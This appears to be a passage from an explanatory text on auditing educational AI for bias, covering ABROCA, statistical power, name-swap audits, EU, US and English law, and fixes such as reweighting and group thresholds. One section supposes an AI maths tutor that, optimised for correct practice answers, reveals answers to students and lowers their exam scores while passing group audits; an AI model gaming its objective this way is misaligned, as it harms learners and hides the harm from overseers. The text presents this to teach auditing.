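A teacher who sees one harsh mark can't tell whether the software marks everyone harshly, marks some students harshly, or made a one-time mistake. Finding out takes an audit, which checks many cases against a standard chosen in advance. Auditors of educational AI have four main methods, and each can miss faults that another would find.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it can miss |
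|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of errors by group | Checks scores or marks against recorded outcomes for each group | Whether mistakes are more frequent or different for some students | Bias in the recorded outcomes, and harm that every group shares |
| Counterfactual audit | Changes only a student's stated or implied identity | Whether identity by itself changes the output | Proxies that stay the same, such as postcode |
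| Inspection of targets and goals | Examines the target, optimisation goal, thresholds and defaults | Which results count and which have no weight | Whether the system achieves its goal |
| Study of outcomes after deployment | Compares students with and without the system | Whether students end up better or worse off | The cause, and what would happen at a different school |

If the model that scored Rosa doesn't use ethnicity, changing the ethnicity in her file leaves her score at 34%, and the model passes a counterfactual audit. It may still overestimate the risk for students from her neighbourhood, which only a comparison of errors would reveal. For a chatbot that comments on essays, the counterfactual audit is more useful, because nobody has a record of the correct comment on each essay to compare the chatbot's comments with.

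Comparing Wisconsin's dropout scores with graduation rates showed that the scores were miscalibrated, but it did not show whether a red label helped anyone. The study that tested whether the label helped appeared eleven years after the department launched the system.

### ABROCA and a gap that averages conceal

Error rates depend on the threshold, so a model can look fair at a threshold of 30% and unfair at 40%. To avoid choosing one threshold, Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area) in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (2019).

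A ROC curve shows how well a model separates two kinds of student. As the threshold gets looser, the model flags more of the students who won't graduate and wrongly flags more of those who will. The curve plots the first share against the second. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen non-graduate has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen graduate. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

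ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

- t is a false positive rate.
- ROC₁(t) is the share of non-graduates the model flags in the first group at that false positive rate.
- ROC₂(t) is the same share in the second group.

Suppose a model gives these results for Hillside and Riverside, with straight lines between the points.

| Graduates wrongly flagged (%) | Non-graduates flagged, Hillside (%) | Non-graduates flagged, Riverside (%) |
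|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 75 | 85 | 95 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The AUC is 0.64 in both neighbourhoods, but the curves cross at a false positive rate of 50%. Below that rate, Hillside's curve is higher, and the area between the two is a triangle 0.5 wide and 0.1 high, or 0.025. Above it, Riverside's curve is higher, and the area between them is the same. ABROCA adds the two areas to get 0.05, whereas subtracting one AUC from the other gives zero because the areas cancel out.

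Half of that 0.05 comes from thresholds few schools would choose, where the model wrongly flags more than half of all graduates. Gardner and colleagues point out that an auditor can limit the calculation to the useful range of thresholds. ABROCA also doesn't show which group is worse off.

A more serious limitation is that ABROCA depends only on how the model ranks students within each group. Suppose a software fault subtracts 20 percentage points from every Riverside student's risk score. The ranking within Riverside doesn't change, so neither does its curve, and ABROCA stays at 0.05. But if the district flags everyone above 30%, it now misses Riverside students whose score should have been 45%. Wisconsin's scores had a fault of this kind, and an audit that relied on ABROCA alone could have missed it.

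Gardner and colleagues tried the measure on five models that predict who will drop out of free online courses. They trained the models on earlier runs of 44 courses and tested them on the latest run of each, comparing the results for men and women. They inferred gender from names and left out students whose names were ambiguous.

| Model | Average AUC | Average ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | 0.715 | 0.028 |
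| Support vector machine | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.035 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.653 | 0.035 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.558 | 0.018 |

Naive Bayes has the smallest gap, but it is not much better than guessing. A model that guessed about everyone would have an ABROCA of zero, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that adding random noise to the predictions can remove the gap. A school should therefore check a model's accuracy before accepting a low ABROCA. The classification tree is the better result because it was the most accurate of the five models and had a smaller gap than the other three that predicted reasonably well.

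### Why small groups make audits unreliable

ABROCA is rarely zero, even when a model is equally good for both groups. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated students for whom the true AUC was 0.8 in each of two equal groups. With 100 students in the test data, the median ABROCA was 0.08 and nearly all values were at least 0.03. The median fell to 0.04 with 500 students and 0.03 with 1,000. Chance differences between the two groups' ROC curves can only add to ABROCA, because the formula ignores their direction. An auditor with a small test set could therefore confidently report a gap that doesn't exist.

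The averages for the online courses were between 0.018 and 0.035, values that a test on 1,000 students would often produce by chance. Those courses averaged about 25,000 test students each, far more than most colleges have, so chance probably explains less of the result there.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) describes a way to check whether a gap between groups could be due to luck. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random, so that "Hillside" and "Riverside" no longer mean anything, and calculates ABROCA again. The auditor repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled value is larger than the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

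The test limits false alarms, but it also needs enough statistical power, the chance of detecting a real gap. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In Borchers's simulations, 1,000 test students in two equal groups were enough only if the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. A difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000. When one group made up only 10% of the students, or 10% had the less common outcome, power stayed low even with 2,000.

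These are large numbers for education. Borchers notes that college studies typically set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which rarely comes to more than 2,000 students. Dang and colleagues used 15.9 million answers from Eedi and found gaps of about 0.02 for pupils eligible for free school meals. A single college would almost certainly have missed gaps that small and might then have reported that its model was fair. Borchers observes that researchers who report fair models have typically not considered statistical power.

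Simpler measures have the same problem. Suppose a college's model misses 8 of 20 Native American students who drop out and 120 of 400 other students who do. The false negative rates are 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points, but the margin of error is about 22 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or 30 points. The college should publish that range, because readers could take "no significant difference" as reassurance when the audit was just too small to tell.

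Borchers suggests pooling data from several colleges, though a pooled result can hide one college where the model works badly. He leaves open how large a gap must be to matter, and says practitioners and policymakers have to help decide. The same gap is less worrying when it means a few students get an unnecessary email than when the system decides who may take algebra.

### Working through a name-swap audit

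*What's in a Name?* (2024) applies counterfactual audits to language models and traces the method to the civil rights movement, when investigators used pairs of people who looked and behaved alike but differed in race. Later researchers sent employers matching résumés with different names. Names are also useful for testing chatbots because developers often add safeguards that respond to explicit mentions of race. These safeguards may be less effective when a prompt only includes a student's name than when it describes the student as Black.

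Suppose a district wants to know whether a grading tool marks essays lower when the writer has a name common among Black Americans. It submits each essay twice, changing only the name, and compares the marks. Because the essay is the same, its quality can't explain a difference in marks.

Randomness can, since a language model may give the same essay a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. The number of essays the district needs is

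n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² / m

- s is the standard deviation of the marks when the tool grades the same essay under the same name repeatedly.
- d is the smallest difference the district wants to be able to detect.
- m is the number of times it submits each essay under each name.
- 2.8 is the value that gives 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

If s is 1 point and the district wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points, it needs 392 essays with one run per name, or 98 essays with four runs per name. Both plans take 784 runs. The formula assumes that the name has the same effect on every essay, but the name might matter for a personal essay and not for a lab report, so 392 different essays are the better choice.

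In the audit of behaviour plans that Chalkbeat reported, Common Sense Media used the opposite design, with one description of one student and 50 runs for each group of names. This is good evidence about that description but much weaker evidence about behaviour plans in general. The audit could also detect only large differences. If 80% of the plans for white-coded names mentioned positive reinforcement, the share for Black-coded names would have to be about 25 percentage points lower for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. MagicSchool promotes its assistant as "an unbiased tool", but an audit of this size couldn't establish that even if it found no difference.

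A district will probably want to check several things. If it compares four groups of names on five measures, such as the mark, the amount of praise and the number of grammar corrections, it makes 20 comparisons. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20 and treats a result as significant only if it would occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time. The district then needs about 750 essays instead of 392. It could avoid many of the extra essays by naming one main comparison before it starts and treating the others as leads to follow up.

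The district should also test for differences in both directions. *What's in a Name?* cites research in which language models favoured minorities across a range of decisions, and a test designed only to find lower marks for minority students would miss bias in their favour.

### What names leave out

A name can suggest a person's race, gender, age and class, so a difference in how a model treats Emily and Lakisha may partly reflect what it associates with income. Names give little information about disability, and Weissburg and colleagues found that disability and income had the largest effect on how models adjusted explanations. A name-swap audit that finds no differences has therefore not tested for some of the most likely problems.

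Swapping names also leaves the student's own words unchanged. Students who grew up with different varieties of English write differently, and the software reacts to those differences with or without a name attached. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of...* tests this by comparing students' maths answers that contained dialect features with versions rewritten in standard English. Small changes in the number of dialect features didn't affect the marks GPT models gave, though changes to the instructions did. The result is reassuring for short maths answers, but it doesn't carry over to essays, where more of the mark depends on language.

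An audit also applies only to the version of the tutor it tested. Many AI tutors combine a company's own instructions with a foundation model, a general language model that the company usually rents from a developer and can replace at any time. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) audited one tutor on more than one foundation model. Testing this way helps locate the source of a problem. If a tutor treats two groups differently on one model and alike on another, with the same instructions, the first model is the likely cause. If the gap appears on every model, the company should look at its instructions. In EduFair-Bench, the size of the tutors' gaps varied with the underlying model, so a school has good reason to ask for a new audit whenever its supplier changes models.

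### Passing every group comparison with a bad goal

Suppose an AI maths tutor is optimised for the share of practice questions students get right. It learns to reveal most of the answer whenever a student hesitates. The school audits it after a term.

| | Hillside | Riverside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice questions right, with the tutor (%) | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Error in the tutor's predictions (points) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
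| Change in hints after a name swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exam score, with the tutor (%) | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Exam score, similar classes without it (%) | 62 | 62 | 0 |

The tutor lowers every student's exam score by 7 points, yet every gap is zero because a group comparison subtracts one group's result from the other's, which removes any harm that both groups share. The harm is visible only in the last two rows, and the school has the last row only because it kept some classes off the tutor. Inspecting the goal would have raised suspicion of harm earlier and with less effort, but it couldn't have shown how large the loss was.

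UPchieve, a US non-profit that offers students free maths tutoring from volunteers, found a milder version of this problem when it tested whether language models could judge how much maths a student knows. Its *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* reports no significant racial bias in the scores. But according to Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024), the team then noticed subtler faults. The model accepted students' statements that they were bad at maths, and it rated most students as "normal". Such an assessment could pass a test for racial bias and still be useless for deciding what to teach next. UPchieve's staff found these faults because they read the results with that purpose in mind.

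Data can't show whether a goal is good, and statisticians have no special authority on what a maths lesson is for, so it makes sense to include teachers and parents when inspecting an AI's goals. An outsider can run a name-swap audit on any chatbot, but inspecting its goals also requires the company's cooperation, because only the company can disclose what it rewarded during training.

### The European Union: rules for 2027 and a ban in force now

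The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school or university, evaluating what students have learned, determining what level of education someone will receive, and watching for forbidden behaviour during tests. Essay scorers and exam-monitoring software are clearly on the list. A dropout score probably counts if Rosa's counsellor uses it to move her to an easier class, but it may not if it only triggers an offer of tutoring. Software that just writes lesson plans isn't on the list, so these rules don't cover the choice between two accounts of Hiroshima.

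The company that supplies the system has the main duty to audit it. The company must examine its data for possible bias, test the system's accuracy, document the results and make human oversight possible. For educational systems, it can generally certify its own compliance without an outside auditor. Public schools and universities must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it.

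These duties were to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package of amendments that postpones them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, and describes the delay as a way to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. The delay makes some sense, since a company can't easily test a system against a standard that nobody has written. But until December 2027, a European school that buys an essay scorer has no right under the Act to expect that anyone has audited it.

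Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI in schools and workplaces that infers people's emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that reports which students look bored is therefore illegal. Software that only tracks where a student is looking during an exam isn't banned, but it counts as high-risk. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses from typed messages that a student is frustrated. Because the ban is based on the software's purpose, it doesn't depend on comparing groups, as the auditing duties do. A camera system that detected boredom equally well in every student would still be illegal.

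The 2026 amendments also make some audits easier. An auditor can't compare errors by ethnicity without knowing students' ethnicity, and European data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The amended version also allows the use of personal data to detect and correct harmful bias in other systems, if this is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place. A company could then check for bias in a homework tutor that isn't high-risk. However, the provision doesn't require universities to record ethnicity, and a group of 20 students would still be too small to study.

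### The United States: intentional discrimination only

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools and most universities. For decades the Department of Education also applied a disparate impact standard, under which a policy could break the rules if it harmed one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. According to *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026), Republican and Democratic administrations had both accepted that schools had to address such effects.

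The old disparate-impact standard suited software well because it did not require proof of motive. The exam-monitoring program at Louisville flagged students with darker skin about five times as often as those with lighter skin, and nobody has suggested that anyone intended this. Under that standard, the department could still have asked a university to justify such a program.

On 23 July 2026 the Education Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without public comment. The department said it made the change because the old rules had pushed schools and universities into "racial balancing" out of fear of federal enforcement. A spokesperson, Sabin Sidney, said that earlier administrations had in effect coerced schools into disciplining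 students differently by race, and that this made classrooms unsafe and harmed learning.

Sixty civil rights and education groups replied in a letter that discrimination isn't always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law thinks districts are more likely to continue a harmful practice if they know the department won't investigate it. He describes the standard as a rule against "unjust and unnecessary" barriers, which is narrower than a rule against every difference in outcomes.

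The department's argument has some force against setting a higher threshold for Black students to close a gap in risk labels, since that would treat students with the same risk differently because of race. But Louisville could have addressed its gap by replacing software that failed to detect faces, which would not have disadvantaged any student. The objection to racial balancing is a reason to limit how schools may respond to a disparity, but a poor reason to stop asking them to explain it.

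Title VI still forbids intentional discrimination, so a school can't deliberately mark Black students down, with or without software. A model that uses race as an explicit predictor, as Wisconsin's did, also seems open to challenge, because it scores two otherwise identical students differently by race. Most of the bias that audits find is harder to challenge under Title VI. Someone who chose a cheap face detector or trained a scorer on old marks usually had no racial purpose, and knowing about a disparity isn't normally enough to prove intent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals, including students, can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact. Other federal laws cover sex and disability, and states can set stricter rules.

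The change may also discourage schools from checking their software for racial bias. Ma reports that the administration regards comparing outcomes across racial groups as a form of discrimination, and that the department has told schools in writing that they can't consider race when they draw up discipline policies. Measuring a model's errors by race is different from using race to decide how to treat a student, but a cautious district lawyer might advise against both. The district then wouldn't learn whether its software works equally well for students of all races.

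On 3 December 2026 the Education Department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of them dealt with bias in AI. The department gave general reasons. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) quotes it as calling the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and saying it aimed to end "federal micromanagement". An expert Modan consulted expects confusion in schools.

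Guidance explains how a department interprets the law, so withdrawing it doesn't legalize any discrimination. But it does leave schools with less information about how to comply. Chalkbeat noted in August 2025 that the department's newer AI guidelines didn't directly address bias. As a result, no general federal rule requires a school or its supplier to audit educational AI for bias, and a district that wants an audit has to require one in its contracts.

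### England: product standards and the equality duty

England's Department for Education published safety standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2025, initially calling them "expectations", and revised them a year later. They are mainly for suppliers and cover areas such as filtering harmful content, protecting pupils' data and testing products before release. The revised version also asks developers to avoid manipulative design and guard against pupils letting the software do their thinking. These points concern what a product is for, which can't be assessed by comparing groups of pupils. For example, a tutor that gave every child the answer equally readily would pass a test for bias but still fall short of the standards.

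The standards aren't law, so their main effect will come through schools refusing to buy products that don't meet them. They also apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover models that predict dropout and wouldn't cover a formula like the one Ofqual used in 2020.

The Equality Act 2010 still prohibits indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact, and requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because the force never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the excuse that the manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The Dutch human rights institute was more lenient with VU Amsterdam, which had relied on Proctorio's information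 during the pandemic. State schools and universities have the same duty as the police, so a state school in England that accepts a supplier's assurance without checking it would be taking a legal risk.

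## Design choices that limit bias or open values to choice

A school that finds a fault in its software can ask for changes to the training data, the threshold, the target, the contract, or the way staff use the output. Changing one of these rarely fixes a fault that came from another. For example, better training data won't give Rosa's counsellor more tutoring hours.

### Changing the data or the training

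Reweighting makes some past students count for more than others in training, so that the outcome is no longer related to the group. Each student's weight is

weight = (share of students in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

Suppose a district trains a model on 1,000 past students, 800 from Hillside and 200 from Riverside. 20% of the Hillside students and 40% of the Riverside students did not graduate on time.

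| | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside, did not graduate | 160 | 1.20 | 192 |
| Hillside, graduated | 640 | 0.95 | 608 |
| Riverside, did not graduate | 80 | 0.60 | 48 |
| Riverside, graduated | 120 | 1.27 | 152 |

For Riverside students who did not graduate, the weight is 0.2 × 0.24 / 0.08, or 0.6. After weighting, both neighbourhoods have a failure rate of 24%.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) show that reweighting multiplies the odds for everyone in a group by the same factor, the overall odds divided by the group's odds, in a well-specified logistic regression that uses the group as a predictor. Here the factor is 0.47 for Riverside and 1.26 for Hillside. A Riverside student's score falls from 45% to 28%, and a Hillside student's rises from 26% to 31%. With a threshold of 30%, the district now flags the Hillside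 student and misses the Riverside one.

If the original records were right, this is a bad result. If the district had recorded many Riverside students as dropouts when they had only moved away, the lower scores could be closer to the truth. Reweighting was designed for cases like the second. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of hiring for technical jobs, where the method gives extra weight to women who were accepted and men who were rejected. Reweighting can therefore offset prejudice in past decisions, but the formula applies the same adjustment when groups really do differ in need.

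Ionescu and colleagues measured the effects of reweighting in 3,000 rounds of simulated data, with health care in mind. When a group made up 20% of the population and had the higher rate of the outcome, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the small group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. When the small group had the lower rate, the share of its cases that the model missed fell by 11.2 points. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation, but their direction follows from the formula.

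A systematic review of fairness research in education reports that most studies found no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That is encouraging for a school that fears it must choose between them. But a method that makes more correct predictions for one group and equally fewer for another will also appear to have no trade-off, because its overall accuracy stays the same.

Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, compared four methods for reducing bias on the records of 25,690 Open University students: reweighting, deleting the demographic attribute, altering the predictors to have the same distribution in every group, and adjusting the scores after training. The first three mostly kept balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of passing and failing students classified correctly) near 78%, with small gaps between groups. Adjusting the scores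 did worst, with lower accuracy and larger gaps by age, deprivation and disability. The predictors included each student's total clicks and average mark, apparently for the whole course. Early warnings have to be made without most of that information, so the methods may work less well for them.

A fairness constraint penalises the model during training for unequal errors. It worked best of the methods Gándara and colleagues tried, though gaps remained. It can reduce whichever gap its builder specifies, but it does not correct a badly chosen target. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) adds that proxies and unrecorded causes limit any method that only adjusts statistical associations.

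Adding real examples helps when a group is too small for a model to learn from, but synthetic records can't supply experiences that a college never recorded. McConvey and colleagues added synthetic records to their Ontario training data to balance the numbers of successful and unsuccessful students. Their model still wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 successful students of unknown gender in the test data (33%), compared with 3.4% of successful women. However, 18 students is a very small sample, and the synthetic records weren't aimed at that group.

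### Separate thresholds for each group

A school that can't retrain its supplier's model can still choose the thresholds for its risk scores. Suppose Hillside and Riverside have 1,000 students each, and the scores are calibrated in both.

| Risk score | Hillside students | Riverside students | Flagged with one threshold of 40% | Flagged with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 300 | Both | Both |
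| 50% | 70 | 100 | Both | Hillside only |
| 30% | 100 | 150 | Neither | Hillside only |
| 10% | 760 | 450 | Neither | Neither |

With one risk threshold for both neighbourhoods, the district misses 56% of the Hillside students who won't graduate and 26% of those in Riverside. Setting the threshold at 20% in Hillside and 60% in Riverside makes both figures 40%, and the district still flags 540 students. But equalising the error rates this way moves help from 100 Riverside students with a 50% risk of not graduating to 100 Hillside students with a 30% risk, even though Riverside has more dropouts. The list now includes 20 fewer students who won't graduate.

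A Riverside student with a score of 50% could fairly object that the district would have helped her if she lived in Hillside. When scores are calibrated, this objection seems decisive for tutoring, because she needs help as much as a Hillside student with the same score, and more than the students who were tutored in her place. The objection is much weaker when scores are miscalibrated. Wisconsin's scores were lower for White students than for non-White students at the same risk, so a single threshold already treated the two groups differently. Separate thresholds could have corrected that, although recalibrating the scores would be better, since a counsellor could then read every score the same way.

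McConvey and colleagues tested two adjustments of this kind on 42,138 student records. One reversed some predictions until successful men and women were about equally likely to be recognised as successful. The other set separate thresholds for men and women so that about half of each group was flagged. The table gives the percentage of successful students who were wrongly flagged and the percentage of unsuccessful students who were missed.

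| | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Women missed | Men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.4 | 6.9 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| Reversed predictions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Separate thresholds | 40.7 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |

The first adjustment nearly closed the gap in wrong flags by flagging very few students, which left most struggling students off the advisers' lists. The second found far more of them, but a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have to give each adviser 100 names in the first weeks of term. Some of that workload comes from the researchers' decision to aim for half. A lower target would have shortened the lists but missed more students.

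Separate thresholds seem more worth trying when the gap in selection rates is large. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested them more widely, on models in eight evaluations from lending to education. They narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Narla reversed the five failures among the large gaps by either requiring a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on separate data. The main education result is based on 395 students, so it is weak evidence about schools in particular. The general finding that a nearly fair model is easy to make worse is plausible, because small gaps are often due to chance.

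### Predicting who would benefit

Changing thresholds or weights does not change the outcome a model is built to predict. A dropout model predicts which students are likely to drop out, and a school that uses it to assign tutoring assumes that these are the students tutoring would help. A model could instead predict the difference between each student's chance of success with tutoring and without it.

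The two can point to different students. In 2017, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 ran an experiment with 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. A random half got extra reminders by text and email. On-time renewals were 37% without the extra reminders and 43% with them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the results to estimate what would have happened if the university could remind only half of the students.

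| Students reminded | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Half least likely to renew on their own | Under a third |
| Random half | A half |
| Half with the largest effects, estimated by a flexible model | 68% |
| Half with the largest effects, estimated by a simple model | About 75% |

Choosing students by risk did worse than choosing them at random. The simple model assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a student with a 5% chance would rise to 7%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 95% chance to 97%. The reminder helps undecided students most. Students who had already left the college, for instance, responded less.

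Stronger help than a text message, such as a tutor or an emergency grant, might do the most for students whom reminders can't reach, so the result doesn't justify generally passing over the students at highest risk. The measured outcome was also narrow, since the deadline wasn't binding and students who renew on time may still leave college. The new target, the largest number of extra renewals, also reflects a value assumption. It gives the lowest priority to the students least likely to renew, although some of them may need the money most. A college could reasonably accept fewer total renewals in order to reach them.

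The larger obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Nobody can observe the same student with and without help, so the estimate requires comparing similar students who differ only in whether they got it. Random assignment creates such groups, but most schools only have records of students who weren't randomly assigned. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) notes that colleges often offer support ad hoc and document it poorly.

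A district with too few tutors could allocate places by lottery among the flagged students, which is at least as fair as ranking them by a doubtful score. Of the students on Rosa's list, 44% graduate on time anyway. An experiment would need about 1,560 students with tutoring and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 49%, but her year group would provide only 25. Finding out which students benefit would take even more students. Athey and colleagues found their individual estimates noisy even with 25,167 students, which is why the simple model beat the flexible one. A state or a large group of colleges would need to run experiments like this.

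### Controls for teachers and students

Some changes need no new model. The best supported is to withhold identity fields from a tutor. Zhao and colleagues changed only the description of the student, so the gaps they found between descriptions can't arise if the tutor never receives one. Withholding does nothing about cues in the student's own writing. It also shouldn't remove information about a need that a teacher has checked, such as large print or shorter instructions, which the school can pass on without naming a disability. For dropout models the benefit may be much smaller, judging by the results of *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*

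The other controls are proposals, and past cases suggest what each could and couldn't do.

If the system showed uncertainty, Rosa's counsellor would see that a score of 34% might be anything from 31% to 37%. This discourages staff from treating a student at 29% very differently from one at 31%. But the range doesn't reveal bias. Wisconsin's scores had a typical margin of about 3 points, yet some White students' scores were about 45 points too low. Showing a narrow range around a wrong score could make the counsellor trust that score more.

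Teachers could also control the tutor's goals, for example by lowering the mastery threshold from 95% to 90% for a topic the class will revisit in spring, or by switching from hints to worked examples for beginners. Students could choose the kind of example or ask for comments only on the argument. There is good reason to give them less control over how much of the answer they see, because students in the Turkish trial didn't notice that the ordinary chatbot had set them back. Letting teachers set a minimum and students choose above it seems sensible, though it would be worth testing against a fixed setting.

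Appeals can correct a mistake about one student if someone with the authority to change the decision reviews new evidence in time. England's autumn exams in 2020 provided new evidence, but too late for many university places. The student also has to know about the decision. McConvey and colleagues describe a hypothetical international student who is struggling in his third language but whom the model rates as likely to succeed. He isn't put on a list or sent a letter, so he has nothing to appeal against. A school can reach students like him only by letting anyone ask for help, whatever their score.

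Wrong flags do much less harm if a school uses a score only to offer help, never to refuse a place or move a student to an easier class. Each wrong flag still takes an adviser's time and may leave a capable student feeling doubted. The rule also does nothing for students who need help but aren't flagged. The school needs to put the rule in writing, or staff may use the scores for other purposes, as happened in Racine.

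### Before the school buys

McConvey and colleagues explain why colleges so often adjust scores afterwards. Staff at the Ontario college had bought a platform that chose the algorithm automatically, and they could see little of its work and could not overrule it. Published remedies may also be impractical. One method the researchers had planned to test would have needed months of computing and more than 100 gigabytes of memory to compare domestic with international students.

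A college has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. It could give each bidder former students' records with the outcomes removed, ask for risk scores, and compare the errors by group. This would expose miscalibration and unequal error rates among the college's own students rather than in a sample the supplier chose. It wouldn't show whether the predicted outcome was a poor choice, because the college would be checking the scores against that same recorded outcome. For a tutor or essay scorer, the college could use a name-swap audit and a set of essays marked by several teachers.

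McConvey and colleagues also propose contracts that disclose the training data and the choice of predictors, require regular audits shared with student representatives, set remedies for excessive gaps, and allow retraining when the student body changes. They did not test these terms, and research they cite gives some reason to doubt that they would work. Many public bodies lack the expertise to judge a supplier's claims, a single college has little bargaining power, and audit rights are often ineffective when the supplier is slow to cooperate. Colleges that buy together could share an expert and would have more bargaining power.

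They also suggest giving student boards authority over fairness criteria. Using the table of errors by gender, such a board would have to decide how many students the college may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer. That isn't a technical question, and students bear both kinds of mistake. Teachers and families have an equal claim to be heard on a school's AI tutor, since they know the purpose of the lessons it replaces. But a board that meets after the contract is signed can discuss only the settings the supplier has left open.

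The school can also decide not to buy the software. That is the right choice when staff couldn't act on its output, as with a list of 100 names per adviser, or when a simpler measure would do, such as sending money to the schools with the most dropouts. The money saved could pay for more help. But declining isn't neutral either, because a school without a risk score still decides whom to tutor, and teachers may overlook quiet students. A fair evaluation compares the software with what the school would actually do without it.

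### Local choice and local prejudice

The case for local control is that schools serve different communities. *Issues with data bias and fairness*, a chapter in an open textbook for teachers, expresses the hope that customised AI could draw on local cultures and meet local needs. A rural school might want word problems about harvests, and a school with many recent immigrants might want a tutor that explains in two languages.

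The objection is that communities also have prejudices. A district committee might tell a civics tutor to leave out Ida B. Wells, or tell an essay scorer to deduct marks for dialect in every subject. The parents with time for evening meetings may live mostly in Hillside. Voting does not protect very small groups, such as non-binary students. The problem is worse with software than with a biased textbook because a single setting applies to every conversation and a dissenting teacher may be unable to work around it.

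Central control doesn't solve this. No Massachusetts committee had asked for Google's restriction on election topics, which left gaps in civics lessons, and a national government can impose its own prejudices on every school at once. A bad local setting harms fewer students, and a neighbouring district can show that another choice is possible, but children who have to attend school in the affected district are still harmed.

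The objection holds against unlimited local choice, but many of these choices could hardly hurt anyone. A community can differ from its neighbours, without wronging a student, on how much practice comes before a new topic, whether examples involve farms or football, and how time is split between maths and art. A local vote should not decide whether the facts taught are true, whether the same essay gets the same mark whatever name is on it, or whether the school reports errors for each group. In many places the law already limits some of these choices.

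The Ida B. Wells example falls between the two. A short civics course can't include everyone, so leaving her out of the standard lesson may be defensible. It is much harder to defend preventing a teacher from adding her, or the tutor from answering a student who asks about her. Publishing the settings would let parents see which of these the district had done.
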